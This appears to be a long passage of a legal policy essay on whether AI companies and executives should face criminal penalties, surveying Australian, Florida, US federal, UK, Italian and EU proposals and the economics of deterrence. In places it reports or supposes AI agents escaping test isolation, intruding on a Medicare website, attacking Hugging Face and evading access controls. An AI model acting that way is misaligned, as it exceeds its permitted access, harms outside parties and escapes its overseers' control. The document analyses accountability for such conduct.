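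Ed Santow, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, expects civil penalties to be more useful than criminal ones. He told Dynamic Business that Australia could follow workplace safety law, with civil penalties for unreasonable conduct and criminal charges for reckless disregard of safety. Australian workplace safety law also places a duty of due diligence on company officers personally, so if parliament followed that model closely, it would have to decide whether to place a similar duty on AI executives. Michael Duffy of Monash University warned of "problems of proof", particularly over whether a harm was foreseeable.

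Ministers have not said how large the penalties would be. Olivia Shen, an expert on national security and AI, thought the Digital Duty of Care, a new law on harmful online content, could be a benchmark. In The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026), she said that lower fines would look like "a slap on the wrist", while much higher ones could drive away investment the government wants. She added that AI companies would find it easier to leave a small market like Australia than the European Union.

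When Shen made the comparison, the maximum fine under the proposed duty of care was A$109.2 million. Two weeks later, the government agreed with the Greens in the Senate to raise it to 5 per cent of global revenue, according to *Big Tech could face billions of dollars in fines* (2026). Parliament passed the law that week. The maximum is now A$109 million (about US$72 million) or 5 per cent of global revenue, whichever is higher, according to Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue* (2026). For a company with annual revenue of US$50 billion, 5 per cent is US$2.5 billion, roughly 35 times the fixed sum.

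The duty of care requires online services to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to their users. It could apply directly to some AI products, since it replaces industry codes that covered chatbots among other services. It would probably not have covered the Medicare intrusion, because an experimental agent that breaks into a government website during a test has no users of the kind the duty protects.

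A parliamentary committee's final report has since made 46 recommendations, including independent auditing, deadlines for incident reports and evaluators with "employee-like access" to developers' systems. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions penalties for non-compliance but no offence for executives. The committee also wants to stop regulators from imposing penalties on the basis of what companies are compelled to report about possible unauthorised activity. That could make any of the penalties described above harder to impose, though regulators could still gather their own evidence.

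Such a protection is meant to make companies report more candidly, since their reports can't be used against them. But Services Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion from OpenAI's email, and might never have known where to look without it. If parliament extended the protection to criminal cases, investigators would have to get their evidence from other sources, such as the embedded evaluators or the agency's server logs.

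### Slabe's model offence

Slabe has proposed a more detailed failure-to-prevent offence, based on a British one that took effect in September 2025. Under the British law, a large organisation is guilty if an employee or other associated person commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless the organisation proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Prosecutors must prove the fraud beyond reasonable doubt, but the organisation only has to show that its procedures were more likely than not reasonable.

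Slabe replaces the employee's fraud with harm caused by an AI system. The prosecution would have to prove two things:

- An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by the legislature.
- The accused company developed and deployed the system, whether it released the system to the public or only used it internally.

The company would then avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Because the offence depends on harm, prosecutors would not need to show that the AI's behaviour met the definition of an existing crime such as fraud or hacking, including the required state of mind.

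In a trial over the Hugging Face attack, the prosecution would present evidence of the damage and trace it to OpenAI's agents. It would not have to show that a manager wanted the attack. Slabe says the case would become "a trial of the safeguards, with evidence, in public". OpenAI would have to explain how it isolated the test, why it reduced the model's safeguards and how closely its staff were watching.

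The harm threshold is a weakness in the proposal, and Slabe leaves the figure open. He was responding to near misses in which, as he acknowledges, the damage was contained. A threshold of a death or many millions of dollars in losses would exclude those incidents. But with a very low threshold, a developer might have to defend itself in criminal court each time an agent crashed someone's website.

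Slabe puts the burden of proving precautions on the company because the company holds the evidence. That is a sensible reason, but a court could then convict a developer when the evidence on its precautions was evenly balanced. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Patterson v. New York* (1977) that legislatures may require an accused to prove a defence, but not to disprove an element of the crime. Slabe describes his proposed offence as in substance negligence with the burden reversed. A developer's lawyers might use that description to argue that negligence is really an element, which the prosecution must prove.

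He considered leaving out the defence, but thought that convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express, and could discourage useful work. He would accept liability without fault for narrower failures, such as missing a reporting deadline or releasing a model without a required audit.

The proposal would punish only the company. After a conviction, a court could order it to withdraw a model, hold back a capability or run a compliance programme under supervision. Slabe previously led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences in Australia that, by contrast, carry up to 25 years in prison for company officers whose negligence causes a death.

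A legislature could extend Slabe's offence to individuals. Slabe points to the American crime of wilfully failing to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, to which TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024. Changpeng Zhao, then chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, pleaded guilty under the same law in 2023 and was later sentenced to four months in prison. The American crime requires wilfulness, but if lawmakers simply added executives to Slabe's offence, an executive could go to prison for failing to prove that the company had been careful.

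### Florida's proposal

The plan that Florida Attorney General Uthmeier announced in September also concerns companies. A convicted company could have to pay fines and compensate victims, accept a court-appointed monitor or, in some cases, suspend its business, according to FOX 13 News. Uthmeier said the law would focus on the "actions and words" of AI systems and could extend to social media companies that use AI.

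Uthmeier spoke of chatbots that "engage in commission of crimes", so the legislature would have to define what a chatbot must do for its company to be guilty. It could ask whether a human who gave the same answers would have been guilty, but that would bring back the problem of intent that Florida's prosecutors already face. Or it could follow Slabe and make the offence depend on the harm and the company's precautions.

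Suspension of business is potentially the harshest penalty in any of the company-only proposals. Losing access to customers in one of the largest American states would harm OpenAI more than a fine of a few million dollars, which would be small for the company. Uthmeier's office was still working out the details with legislators when he announced the plan, so its fault element and defences were not yet settled.

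### Twenty years for building superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. It would permanently prohibit developing or deploying superintelligence, and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator introduced safety rules. "Persons or entities" that broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, according to NDTV Profit (2026). The prison term could apply only to individuals.

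Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs* gives a similar account to NDTV Profit's, with the same 20-year maximum and the same comparison with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Neither outlet reports what prosecutors would have to prove about a person's state of mind. Both also make mistakes about the sponsors. NDTV Profit at one point wrongly calls Sanders a senator from Virginia, and Tom's Hardware misspells Casar's name and wrongly calls him a senator.

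That omission matters for anyone who might be charged. One existing federal crime with a 20-year maximum covers people who wilfully take part in a nuclear weapons programme run by a foreign terrorist power. Those people know what they are building, but a developer that starts to train a model can't be sure how capable it will be, and researchers disagree about how to recognise superintelligence. If the law required knowledge, an executive could say the result was a surprise, but without that requirement, executives and engineers could face long sentences for misjudging an experiment.

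American courts might read a knowledge requirement into the offence themselves. The Supreme Court did this in *Staples v. United States* (1994), a case about an unregistered machine gun, although the statute did not mention knowledge. One of its reasons was the severity of the penalty, which was a maximum of ten years in prison. A court would have an even stronger reason to do so with a 20-year maximum.

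The temporary pause would be easier to enforce than the permanent ban if the law defined advanced AI by something measurable, such as the computing power used in training. An executive who approved a training run above a published limit could hardly claim not to know its size. The offence would then punish the approval, which comes before any harm occurs, and records would show who gave it.

The bill would create a cabinet-level agency to enforce the ban in the United States. For developers abroad, the sponsors want the country to pursue a worldwide ban through international agreements and coordination with allies.

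Tom's Hardware expects strong opposition from Republicans aligned with President Trump and from pro-business Democrats. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, though Sanders and Casar could reintroduce it.

### Managers and executives in European law

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, by contrast, managers become liable mainly when their company defies the communications regulator, Ofcom. Ofcom can demand information from an online service and require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. If the company then commits an offence by failing to comply, the named manager is also guilty unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. Giving Ofcom false information and destroying evidence are separate offences.

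A manager can also become liable over the protection of children. If Ofcom finds that a service has broken certain duties, it can order the company to put things right, and ignoring the order without a reasonable excuse is a crime. An officer of the company is also guilty if they consented to the offence, knowingly let it happen, or caused it through neglect. The most serious offences under these provisions carry up to two years in prison.

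This makes the manager's knowledge much easier to prove. Ofcom has already told the company in writing what it must do, so prosecutors do not have to reconstruct what an executive foresaw before a test went wrong. The same approach could make it a crime for a named AI executive to let their company ignore a regulator's questions about an intrusion or defy an order to stop a dangerous test. But the regulator has to know enough to ask, and no Australian authority knew about the Medicare intrusion until OpenAI reported it.

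The Act covers search engines and services on which users share content with each other, so it applies to some chatbots but not to every use of a model. It wasn't written for AI developers, and even where it covers a developer's public chatbot, it would not normally apply to an experimental agent in an internal test.

Italy's Law 132/2025, which took effect in October 2025, is closer to the conduct at issue in the 2026 incidents. It gave the government twelve months to write decrees that include new offences of failing to adopt or update safety measures when producing, marketing or professionally using AI systems. The failure would have to create a concrete danger to life, public or individual safety, or state security, and could be either intentional or negligent.

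Italian prosecutors would not have to wait for someone to be hurt, because the offence requires only danger. They could bring charges over an escaped agent that nearly disabled a hospital's network, if a missing safeguard had created the danger. They probably could not do so over the Medicare intrusion, which does not seem to have endangered anyone.

The Italian approach also begins with individuals, because only people can formally commit crimes under Italian law. Companies bear a parallel "administrative" liability, with heavy sanctions, for certain crimes that people commit in their interest. Law 132/2025 directs the government to clarify how responsibility should fall on individuals and companies, taking into account how much control they actually had over the AI system. That could protect a junior engineer who had no say over a test and expose the executive who approved it to prosecution.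 Nobody can be charged under the mandate itself, because only a decree can create the offences and set the sentences.

Italy's parliament ordered its government to draft criminal offences for missing AI safeguards more than a year before Australia's failure-to-prevent offence, which Dynamic Business describes as a potential "world first". The Australian offence may still be the first corporate offence in those exact terms.

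In February 2026 Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said his government would make platform executives criminally liable for failing to remove illegal or hateful content. He also promised to criminalise manipulating algorithms to amplify illegal content. These measures would affect an AI executive mainly if their company also ran a social network. EU law limits what Spain can do, because it generally protects a platform from liability for what users post unless the platform knew about the illegal material and failed to act quickly.

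### Fines under the EU AI Act and American state laws

The EU AI Act, the most extensive AI law in force, contains no prison sentences. Its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, apply to the provider, which is normally the company. The European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks these rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For practices that the Act bans, such as certain kinds of manipulation, the maximum rises to 7 per cent or €35 million.

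California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.002 per cent of that revenue, compared with up to 3 per cent under the EU AI Act.

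These new state laws arguably did not require a report of the Hugging Face attack, according to a July 2026 analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena in the legal publication Lawfare, which Slabe cites. If that is right, adding prison sentences to the existing reporting duties would not have exposed OpenAI's executives to prosecution for not reporting it.

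## Why punish the executive and not only the company?

Most new AI laws and proposals would punish only the company. People who want to prosecute executives as well usually argue that a fine on the company does little to deter the person making the decision. Economists and lawyers have studied this problem since the 1960s, and their work supports personal liability more clearly than it supports prison. Another argument is that some conduct deserves public condemnation, which only a criminal conviction can express, whether or not it deters anyone.

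### How a fine is supposed to deter

The economic theory of deterrence owes most to the economist Gary Becker. His *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. A threat therefore works when the expected sanction exceeds the expected gain. *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee 1981) gives an example. To deter a company that expects to make $1 million from an offence and has a 25 per cent chance of getting caught, the fine has to be more than $4 million.

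Becker's essay is hard to use in support of imprisoning executives, because he thought courts should use fines "whenever feasible". A fine moves money from the offender to the public, while a prison sentence requires guards and buildings and takes up the prisoner's working time. Critics said that fines let people buy the right to commit an offence. Becker replied that a prison sentence is also a price, measured in months. But he accepted that fines are not enough when the harm exceeds what the offender can pay.

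The case for prosecuting AI executives therefore needs to show that company fines fail in a way that larger company fines would not fix.

### Where company fines fall short

One limit on fines as a deterrent is the company's wealth. Coffee imagines a company worth $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime, with an 8 per cent chance of being caught. To deter the crime, the fine would have to be at least $12.5 million, which the company does not have, so threatening it with $20 million would make no difference. He calls this the "deterrence trap".

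The largest AI developers are worth much more than that, but they could also cause much more harm. If a developer's agents shut down a country's power grid, the losses might exceed everything the company owned. A low chance of detection makes the problem worse. If the authorities detected only one in ten intrusions like the one in the Medicare case, the fine would have to be ten times the gain to deter them.

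Shareholders also bear most of a company's fine. Consider a hypothetical chief executive who owns 2 per cent of a developer and stands to make $500 million personally by releasing a model early. The release breaks the law, and the company is fined $600 million. The executive's share of that loss is $12 million, so they still gain $488 million, even though the punishment was certain. Even a fine of $1.5 billion, the EU AI Act's 3 per cent maximum for a developer with $50 billion in revenue, would cost the executive only $30 million.

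The fine would have to reach $25 billion to wipe out the executive's gain. Other shareholders, including employees and pension savers who had no say in the release, would pay 98 per cent of it. Coffee points out that judges are reluctant to impose penalties that fall on blameless people. Very heavy penalties may also weaken a company's internal controls. Hamdani and Klement argue that such penalties can discourage professional firms, such as accountants, from monitoring their own members, though an AI developer is a different kind of business.

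The illustration depends on where the $500 million comes from. If it were 2 per cent of a $25 billion rise in the company's value, every shareholder would have gained in proportion, and the $600 million fine would be too small to deter any of them. A large enough fine on the company could then deter the executive too. But executives can profit in ways that other shareholders don't, for instance through a bonus for launching on time or by selling their shares before the harm comes to light. The executive then keeps the gain, while whoever owns the company later bears the fine.

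Managers may also fear losing their jobs more than their company's conviction. In another of Coffee's examples, a company that commits an offence has a 40 per cent chance of being caught, but a manager who obeys the law has a 50 per cent chance of being dismissed for missing a profit target. The manager therefore has a reason to break the law even though the company would rather obey it.

Coffee, writing in 1981 about large companies with many separate divisions, concluded that most corporate crime starts in lower and middle management, under pressure from targets set higher up. At an AI developer, the decision to release a flagship model probably reaches the chief executive, but the decision to allow internet access during a test may not. A law aimed only at the chief executive could miss the person who made the dangerous choice, although it would give the chief executive a reason to ask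 about such choices.

Coffee wanted prosecutors to pursue both the company and the individuals. Prosecutors can use the same evidence against both, often in the same trial, and each defendant has an incentive to testify against the others in return for a lighter sentence.

### Can a company discipline its own staff?

Punishing only the company may not make its employees careful enough, because an employee can often cause far more harm than the company can take back from them. Polinsky and Shavell (1993) show this in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*. Opponents of personal liability can reply that a company facing a large enough fine will police its own employees by dismissing them, withholding their pay or suing them. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a company liable for all the harm it causes will do what it can to make its employees careful, but not that this will always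 be enough.

In their example, an accident would cause $500,000 of harm. An employee can reduce the chance of an accident from 4 per cent to 1 per cent by taking care, at a personal cost of $2,000. This is worthwhile for society because it reduces the expected harm by $15,000. But if the worst the company can do after an accident is withhold the employee's pay of about $32,000, the extra three-percentage-point risk from carelessness gives the employee an expected loss of about $970. That is less than the $2,000 cost of taking care, so the employee is better off being careless.

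Now suppose the state can also fine the employee $100,000. Pay rises to about $33,000 to make up for the risk, so an accident would cost the employee about $133,000. Carelessness now has an expected cost of $4,000, so it makes sense to spend $2,000 on care.

The company also benefits, because it saves more on accidents than it spends on higher pay. Its expected cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $38,000. Polinsky and Shavell would reduce the company's liability by the amount of the employee's fine, so that the company and the employee together pay for exactly the harm done.

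In their model, making the company pay more than the harm it caused would generally not have the same effect, because the company already has every reason to discipline its employees and has run out of ways to do it. They make an exception for companies that often escape liability, whose fines should be higher to compensate.

Polinsky and Shavell would use prison only when the largest possible fine is too small to deter negligence, and generally only against employees who had been negligent. The company would pay for the harm whether or not anyone was negligent. If courts never made mistakes, the threat of prison could make employees careful without anyone going to prison. Because courts do make mistakes, fear of a wrongful conviction could make people too cautious or lead them to give up useful work. This is a serious concern in AI, where experts still disagree about what reasonable care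 requires.

Their model fits a middle manager better than a founder. It assumes the company is willing and able to discipline its employees, but a board may be unwilling or unable to discipline a founder who controls it. The argument that companies will police themselves is therefore weakest for the people at the top.

However, some AI executives are billionaires, whereas Polinsky and Shavell assumed that even senior officers would rarely have more than a few million dollars, except perhaps at very large companies. A court with the power to do so could fine the executive in the illustration $600 million, more than the $500 million gain, without sending anyone to prison.

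The case for prison is stronger when the harm exceeds even a billionaire's fortune, when the chance of conviction is low, or when the law caps personal fines at a low amount. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992), writing about environmental damage, describe prison as a possible "second best" when a person's assets or legal limits make fines too weak. Becker adds that a high earner generally loses more from a given sentence because their time is worth more. This also gives them a reason to spend more on lawyers.

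### Insurance, indemnification and prison

A personal fine deters an executive only if the executive pays it. Companies often promise to cover the legal costs and penalties that their officers incur through their work, which is called indemnification. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *Indemnification of officers, directors, employees and agents; insurance* allows a company to pay an officer's legal fees, settlements and fines in a criminal case if the officer acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to believe the conduct was unlawful.

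A new offence would be easier to prove if it had no fault element, but an executive convicted of it might still have acted in good faith, so the company could pay the fine. A conviction for fraud or another intentional crime would usually rule out good faith, and the company could not then pay.

Companies also buy directors' and officers' insurance, which can cover some claims that the company may not indemnify. Morgan Lewis' *Delaware Fully Embraces Captive Insurance* (2022) explains that Delaware now expressly lets companies provide this cover through a "captive" insurer, generally one they own or control. Policies commonly exclude deliberate crimes and fraud, but insurers may still have to pay for the defence until a court has decided the case.

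The Delaware Court of Chancery's *InterMune v. Harkonen* (2024) shows how long it can take to convict an executive. In August 2002 Scott Harkonen, chief executive of the biotechnology company InterMune, issued a press release claiming that the company's drug reduced deaths by 70 per cent among some patients with a lung disease, although the trial had missed its main goal and all ten secondary goals. He resigned in June 2003, before the Justice Department began investigating in 2004. A jury convicted him of wire fraud in September 2009.

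By November 2008, before the trial began, InterMune had used up a $10 million insurance policy and the first $5 million layer of additional cover. After Harkonen was convicted, two other insurers demanded their money back, and InterMune settled with them and sued him. A "successful" defence would have entitled him to indemnification, but the Delaware courts held that his presidential pardon did not make his defence successful. A ruling in August 2024, nearly 15 years after the verdict, allowed InterMune to recover the money from him.

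Harkonen faced a maximum of 20 years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The judge sentenced him to three years of probation, including six months of home confinement, with a $20,000 fine and 200 hours of community service. An insurer or employer could easily have paid the fine if the law had allowed it, but nobody else could have served home confinement or a prison term for him. Coffee argues that the disgrace of a conviction also punishes a white-collar defendant severely, and matters less to a company. But an executive deciding how much to fear prosecution would consider the sentences that people like Harkonen receive, as well as the 20-year maximum.

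A company could offer an executive a higher salary for accepting the risk of prison. This would weaken the deterrent much less than promising to pay their fines, because the executive would receive the salary whether or not they broke the law and would still want to avoid prison. A promise to pay fines removes much of the reason to avoid them. Polinsky and Shavell would still let a company indemnify an employee if the two together had to pay for all the harm, since the company would then bear the cost of any carelessness it encouraged.

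### What the advocates want

The economist Dean Baker, writing in Common Dreams, compares reckless AI development to drunk driving, which he says is punished with jail because it greatly increases the chance of an accident. He wants the same standard for companies that test AI without appropriate safeguards. He thinks the companies should be fully liable for any harm, and that executives such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk should know they could spend much of the rest of their lives in prison. One of his hypothetical cases is an AI system that hacks a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes. He does not trust the Trump administration to prosecute in the public interest, so he looks to the states.

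Baker's comparison with drunk driving is a better argument for a new offence based on danger, like the one planned in Italy, than for his view that existing laws are enough. Police can charge a drunk driver who has not hit anyone because legislatures made the dangerous conduct itself a crime and set a measurable blood alcohol limit. No such offence exists for dangerous AI tests, and experts have not agreed on how to measure how dangerous a test is.

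Some support for personal liability comes from investors in the industry. Tsetis (2026), who has invested in Anthropic and xAI, argues in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* that executives can make billions from decisions that endanger the public while risking nothing themselves. He wants consequences only for executives who knowingly release dangerous systems, underfund their safety teams or ignore their warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He has not endorsed prison, and writes that whether this accountability should be civil or criminal "is not for me to say".

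Tsetis says that legal responsibility for his supplements kept him awake at night and made him look for dangers that were not on a safety checklist. It also made him want to hear about problems early, though the threat of prison could make employees reluctant to put bad news in writing. Tsetis's experience is relevant because the federal law used against John Park, the supermarket president, also covers supplements. Still, this is one founder's account of his own behaviour, and regulators understand the risks of supplements much better than those of advanced AI.

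*It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* (Meyer, 2026) compares AI executives to the tobacco executives who hid what they knew about the dangers of smoking. Meyer, a former chief technologist at the US consumer finance regulator, thinks prosecutors should ask what AI companies and their executives knew, and when. She describes Florida's criminal investigation as covering both OpenAI and Altman, but the state's announcement named only OpenAI and ChatGPT.

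Meyer also suggests tying executives' pay to safety outcomes and naming the people responsible for each product launch. In the earlier illustration, a company could hold back the $500 million for several years and cancel it if the model caused serious harm. That would reduce the gain from an early release without requiring a prosecution. Naming the people responsible would also help prosecutors know whose decisions to investigate.

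### Does condemnation require a convicted person?

Becker would have turned much of criminal law into a system of compensation, in which an act counted as a crime only if the offender could not pay for the harm. Many people would find this unsatisfactory. If an executive knowingly exposed hospital patients to danger, paying for the damage would not make it right, and a court states that publicly by convicting the executive of a crime.

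Some people doubt that a criminal conviction can condemn a company. Edward Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor of England, is said to have asked how a company could have a conscience when it had "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". On that view, a conviction doesn't mean very much unless it names a human being.

*In Defense of Corporate Criminal Liability* (2000) argues instead that the public can condemn a company in its own right, and that a civil judgment is no substitute for this, because companies can express moral judgments and have identities in the community distinct from those of their owners, managers and employees. The reaction to the Medicare intrusion gives this view some support, since much of the Australian criticism was aimed at OpenAI itself.

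Whether convicting the company is enough depends on how the harm came about. Suppose a developer's engineers asked for better monitoring before a dangerous test, and one executive refused to save money. Convicting only the company would not condemn that executive's choice, and some of the disgrace would fall on the engineers, who were right. But if dozens of employees each assumed someone else was watching the test, the fault would lie mainly in how the company organised its work. Convicting the chief executive as well would be fair only if that person had ignored a clear duty to fix the problem.

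The condemnation argument therefore supports personal liability only where prosecutors can prove that an individual was seriously at fault. It gives little support to the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which requires no such proof. A government that wanted to use that doctrine against AI executives would have to defend it mainly as a deterrent.

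## What could go wrong if executives face prison?

AI researcher Toby Walsh thinks the people in charge of AI companies should be criminally liable. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes him as saying that these companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". Someone who agrees with him about fines could still oppose prison, because the law might punish people who weren't responsible, or the threat might make those responsible hide what they know.

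### When no single person knew enough

Suppose an engineer knows that a test environment has a route to the internet. A researcher on another team knows that the model has tried to get around access controls before. The manager who approves the test knows neither fact. Together they know enough to stop the test, but none of them consciously takes the risk.

When the accused is a company, American courts sometimes add together what different employees knew and treat the total as the company's knowledge, as Mukherjee and Chang explain. Krook describes the Australian idea of "systems intentionality", under which a company's policies and practices can show its state of mind. Neither approach helps a prosecutor convict a manager. In a 2024 civil case about a vocational college that had removed checks on its enrolments, Australia's High Court held both the college and one of its executives liable,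 but it based the executive's liability on what he himself knew.

Prosecutors in corporate cases often fail because they cannot find out who knew what. According to Just Security, AI adds another difficulty because models are unpredictable, so there may be no clearly blameworthy person even when all the facts are known.

The usual reply is to make someone responsible in advance. The Australian Government's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks*, a guide for public agencies and large organisations, recommends naming an executive to be accountable for the risks from the organisation's own use of AI and from attackers' use of it. This is only advice, but a statute could require a developer to name an executive for each high-risk test. That executive would have to find out what the model could connect to, ask about earlier incidents and record the decision.

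In the example, the manager could then be guilty of failing to ask, even if a prosecutor could not prove that they knew of the danger. Failing to ask is much easier to prove than knowledge, but it is also less blameworthy than going ahead despite a known risk, so it would justify a shorter sentence, or perhaps only a fine.

### What counts as reasonable care?

Many of the proposed offences depend on whether the accused took reasonable steps, but few people can say with confidence what those steps are for the most advanced models. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that even in civil law, courts have yet to work out what duty of care these developers owe.

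Civil courts can settle such questions after an accident. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but the court still found that the owner had breached the duty of care and had to pay, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Sending the owner to prison on the same reasoning would have been much harder to defend.

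American courts can strike down a criminal statute if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, but they do not demand complete precision. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that criminal antitrust law was too vague, and observed that people are often punished for misjudging a matter of degree. Juries also decide whether drivers and doctors were grossly negligent, but they can compare a driver or doctor with thousands of others doing the same work. They would have few executives to compare with an AI executive, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models.

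A legislature could avoid much of this uncertainty by punishing breaches of written duties. The obligations Australia is considering vary in precision. A duty to notify the government of incidents would be clear if it came with a deadline, and the government's review of the Medicare intrusion recommended considering "time-bound" reporting. A duty to manage "serious risks" would leave a jury with almost the same question as before. Parliament could reserve prison for breaches of the precise duties and enforce the rest with civil penalties.

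Another option is to hold executives to their own company's published safety framework. If the framework required a model to pass a certain test before release, an executive who released it after it failed could not claim they had no warning. But this would let each company set the standard for its own executives' criminal liability, and executives at the most careful companies would face the greatest risk of prosecution because their companies had promised the most. A regulator would have to set minimum requirements for every framework.

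People can comply with written duties without making anything safer. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, which found that serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance and that people overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge". An AI executive could complete every required form and still run a dangerous test. A legislature that wanted a clear offence would have to accept that some people who behaved badly would not be guilty of it.

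### Blaming the safety team

Safety and compliance staff are easy targets for a prosecutor because the risk assessments they write prove that they knew about the danger. The executive who overruled them may have seen only a short summary. After the Uber crash in Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver but nobody who had designed or approved the testing programme.

Naming a responsible person in advance could make this worse, because a company might choose somebody expendable. The criminologist John Braithwaite interviewed pharmaceutical executives for a book published in 1984 and learned that some American companies had a "vice-president responsible for going to jail". The people in this role accepted the risk in return for promotion.

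A better approach is to place the duty on whoever actually has the power to stop the project, whatever their job title. A head of safety who can formally veto a release doesn't have that power if the chief executive can reverse the veto, and neither does an engineer who can halt a test with a single command but needs a manager's permission to do so. The legal test could be who made the final decision and who in the company could have reversed it. A safety manager who objected and was overruled would then not be liable, because the duty would fall on the person who overruled them.

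The people with the power to stop a project often don't know why it should stop, and the threat of prosecution gives them a reason to stay ignorant. The law would also have to require that serious warnings reach them and that they reply in writing. Otherwise, a chief executive could avoid liability by discouraging staff from bringing them bad news.

### Warnings and incident reports

Employees protect themselves by putting warnings in writing, but prosecutors can use those warnings to help convict the executives who receive them. Executives might therefore ask staff to raise concerns by phone, or to send them through the company's lawyers so that legal privilege could be used to withhold them from investigators. Safety work would suffer, because engineers on other projects could not learn from warnings that nobody had written down.

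Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the work on the duty of care, raises a similar concern about civil liability in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. He argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, even though society relies heavily on them to find those risks. The threat of prison would probably strengthen this effect, since the people deciding what to investigate would be protecting their own liberty as well as the company's money.

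Kierans and colleagues argue, by contrast, that good records reduce a responsible developer's exposure to liability, and cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said the same about the nuclear industry. Both effects are plausible, because a record of the reasons for a decision helps an executive who had good reasons and harms one who did not. A due-diligence defence that the accused must prove, as in Slabe's model offence, would encourage record-keeping, since an executive with no records would have little to show the court.

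Incident reports create a more direct conflict with criminal law. In many countries, the privilege against self-incrimination lets people refuse to answer official questions if their answers might help convict them of a crime. Companies do not have this privilege in Australia or the United States, so either country could order a developer to report an intrusion. But the facts in the report have to come from people, some of whom may have approved the test that went wrong.

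An employee who can lawfully refuse to answer the police may still lose their job for refusing to answer their employer. If they do answer, the company may put their answers in its report, and prosecutors could try to use the report against them. An employee who expects this might leave out the most important details.

OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they can currently choose whether to notify the authorities, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. If Australia made executives criminally liable for intrusions without also requiring companies to report them, executives would have a strong reason to stay quiet.

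### Does limited-use protection cover individuals?

Limited-use protection is meant to reduce this conflict by restricting what the authorities can do with the information a company reports. Australia's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence wants to extend it to what AI companies must tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. The government's own review more tentatively suggested exploring protections, modelled on existing ones, for AI developers "and others" who report incidents and near misses.

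One existing model is Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 (Australian Government, 2024). Businesses covered by the Act must report a ransom payment to hackers within 72 hours. The authorities cannot use the report to investigate or penalise most civil breaches by the business. They can use it as a lead when investigating a crime by the business, but prosecutors generally cannot use it as evidence against the business at trial. The main exceptions are prosecutions for giving false information or obstructing officials.

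Individuals get much less protection. The Act prevents people from suing officers and employees for damages over a report made in good faith. But the ban on using the report as evidence applies only to proceedings against "the reporting business entity". If a report stated that the chief executive had personally approved an illegal payment, prosecutors could argue that it was admissible against them. The defence might reply that the Act lists the purposes for which officials can use a report, and that prosecuting an executive is not clearly among them.

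The Act was also designed to encourage businesses that are victims of an attack to report it to the government. In the Medicare case, the company that reported the intrusion had caused it. Extending the same protection to developers would mean giving it to a possible suspect.

Piper Alderman's summary of the committee's proposal does not mention criminal trials of individuals. If parliament copied the wording of the 2024 Act, the developer would be protected, but the executives who decide how quickly and how fully to report might not be.

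Parliament could extend the ban on evidence to individuals, but it would have to decide how far the ban should go. A broad ban can obstruct prosecutions, as it has in the United States. When American authorities force a person to testify despite the privilege against self-incrimination, prosecutors can't use the testimony or any evidence derived from it against that person. Oliver North, a White House aide involved in secret arms sales to Iran, testified to Congress on those terms in 1987. He was later convicted, but an appeals court set aside the convictions in 1990 because his testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. A similar rule for AI incidents could let an executive block a prosecution by making sure the company's report was thorough.

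A narrower rule seems more workable. Prosecutors could not use an incident report against anyone who had contributed to it honestly, but they could follow its leads and use the company's ordinary records, such as emails from before the incident. Failing to report, or lying in a report, would be a separate offence. Hiding an incident would then be riskier for an executive than disclosing it.

### Who would still want the job?

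Fear of prison could also stop executives from doing useful work. Suppose a new model would help hospitals diagnose cancer earlier but carries a small risk of serious harm. Patients would get most of the benefit, but only the executive who approved the release would risk prison. The executive might therefore delay the model even if society would be better off with it.

The threat of prison could also affect who takes these jobs. A cautious candidate for chief executive of a developer might estimate a 2 per cent chance of going to prison while in the job, while a reckless one, who gives the law little thought, might estimate 0.1 per cent. The cautious candidate is more likely to turn the job down or ask for far more money, so the board may end up hiring the reckless one, whom the law was most meant to deter.

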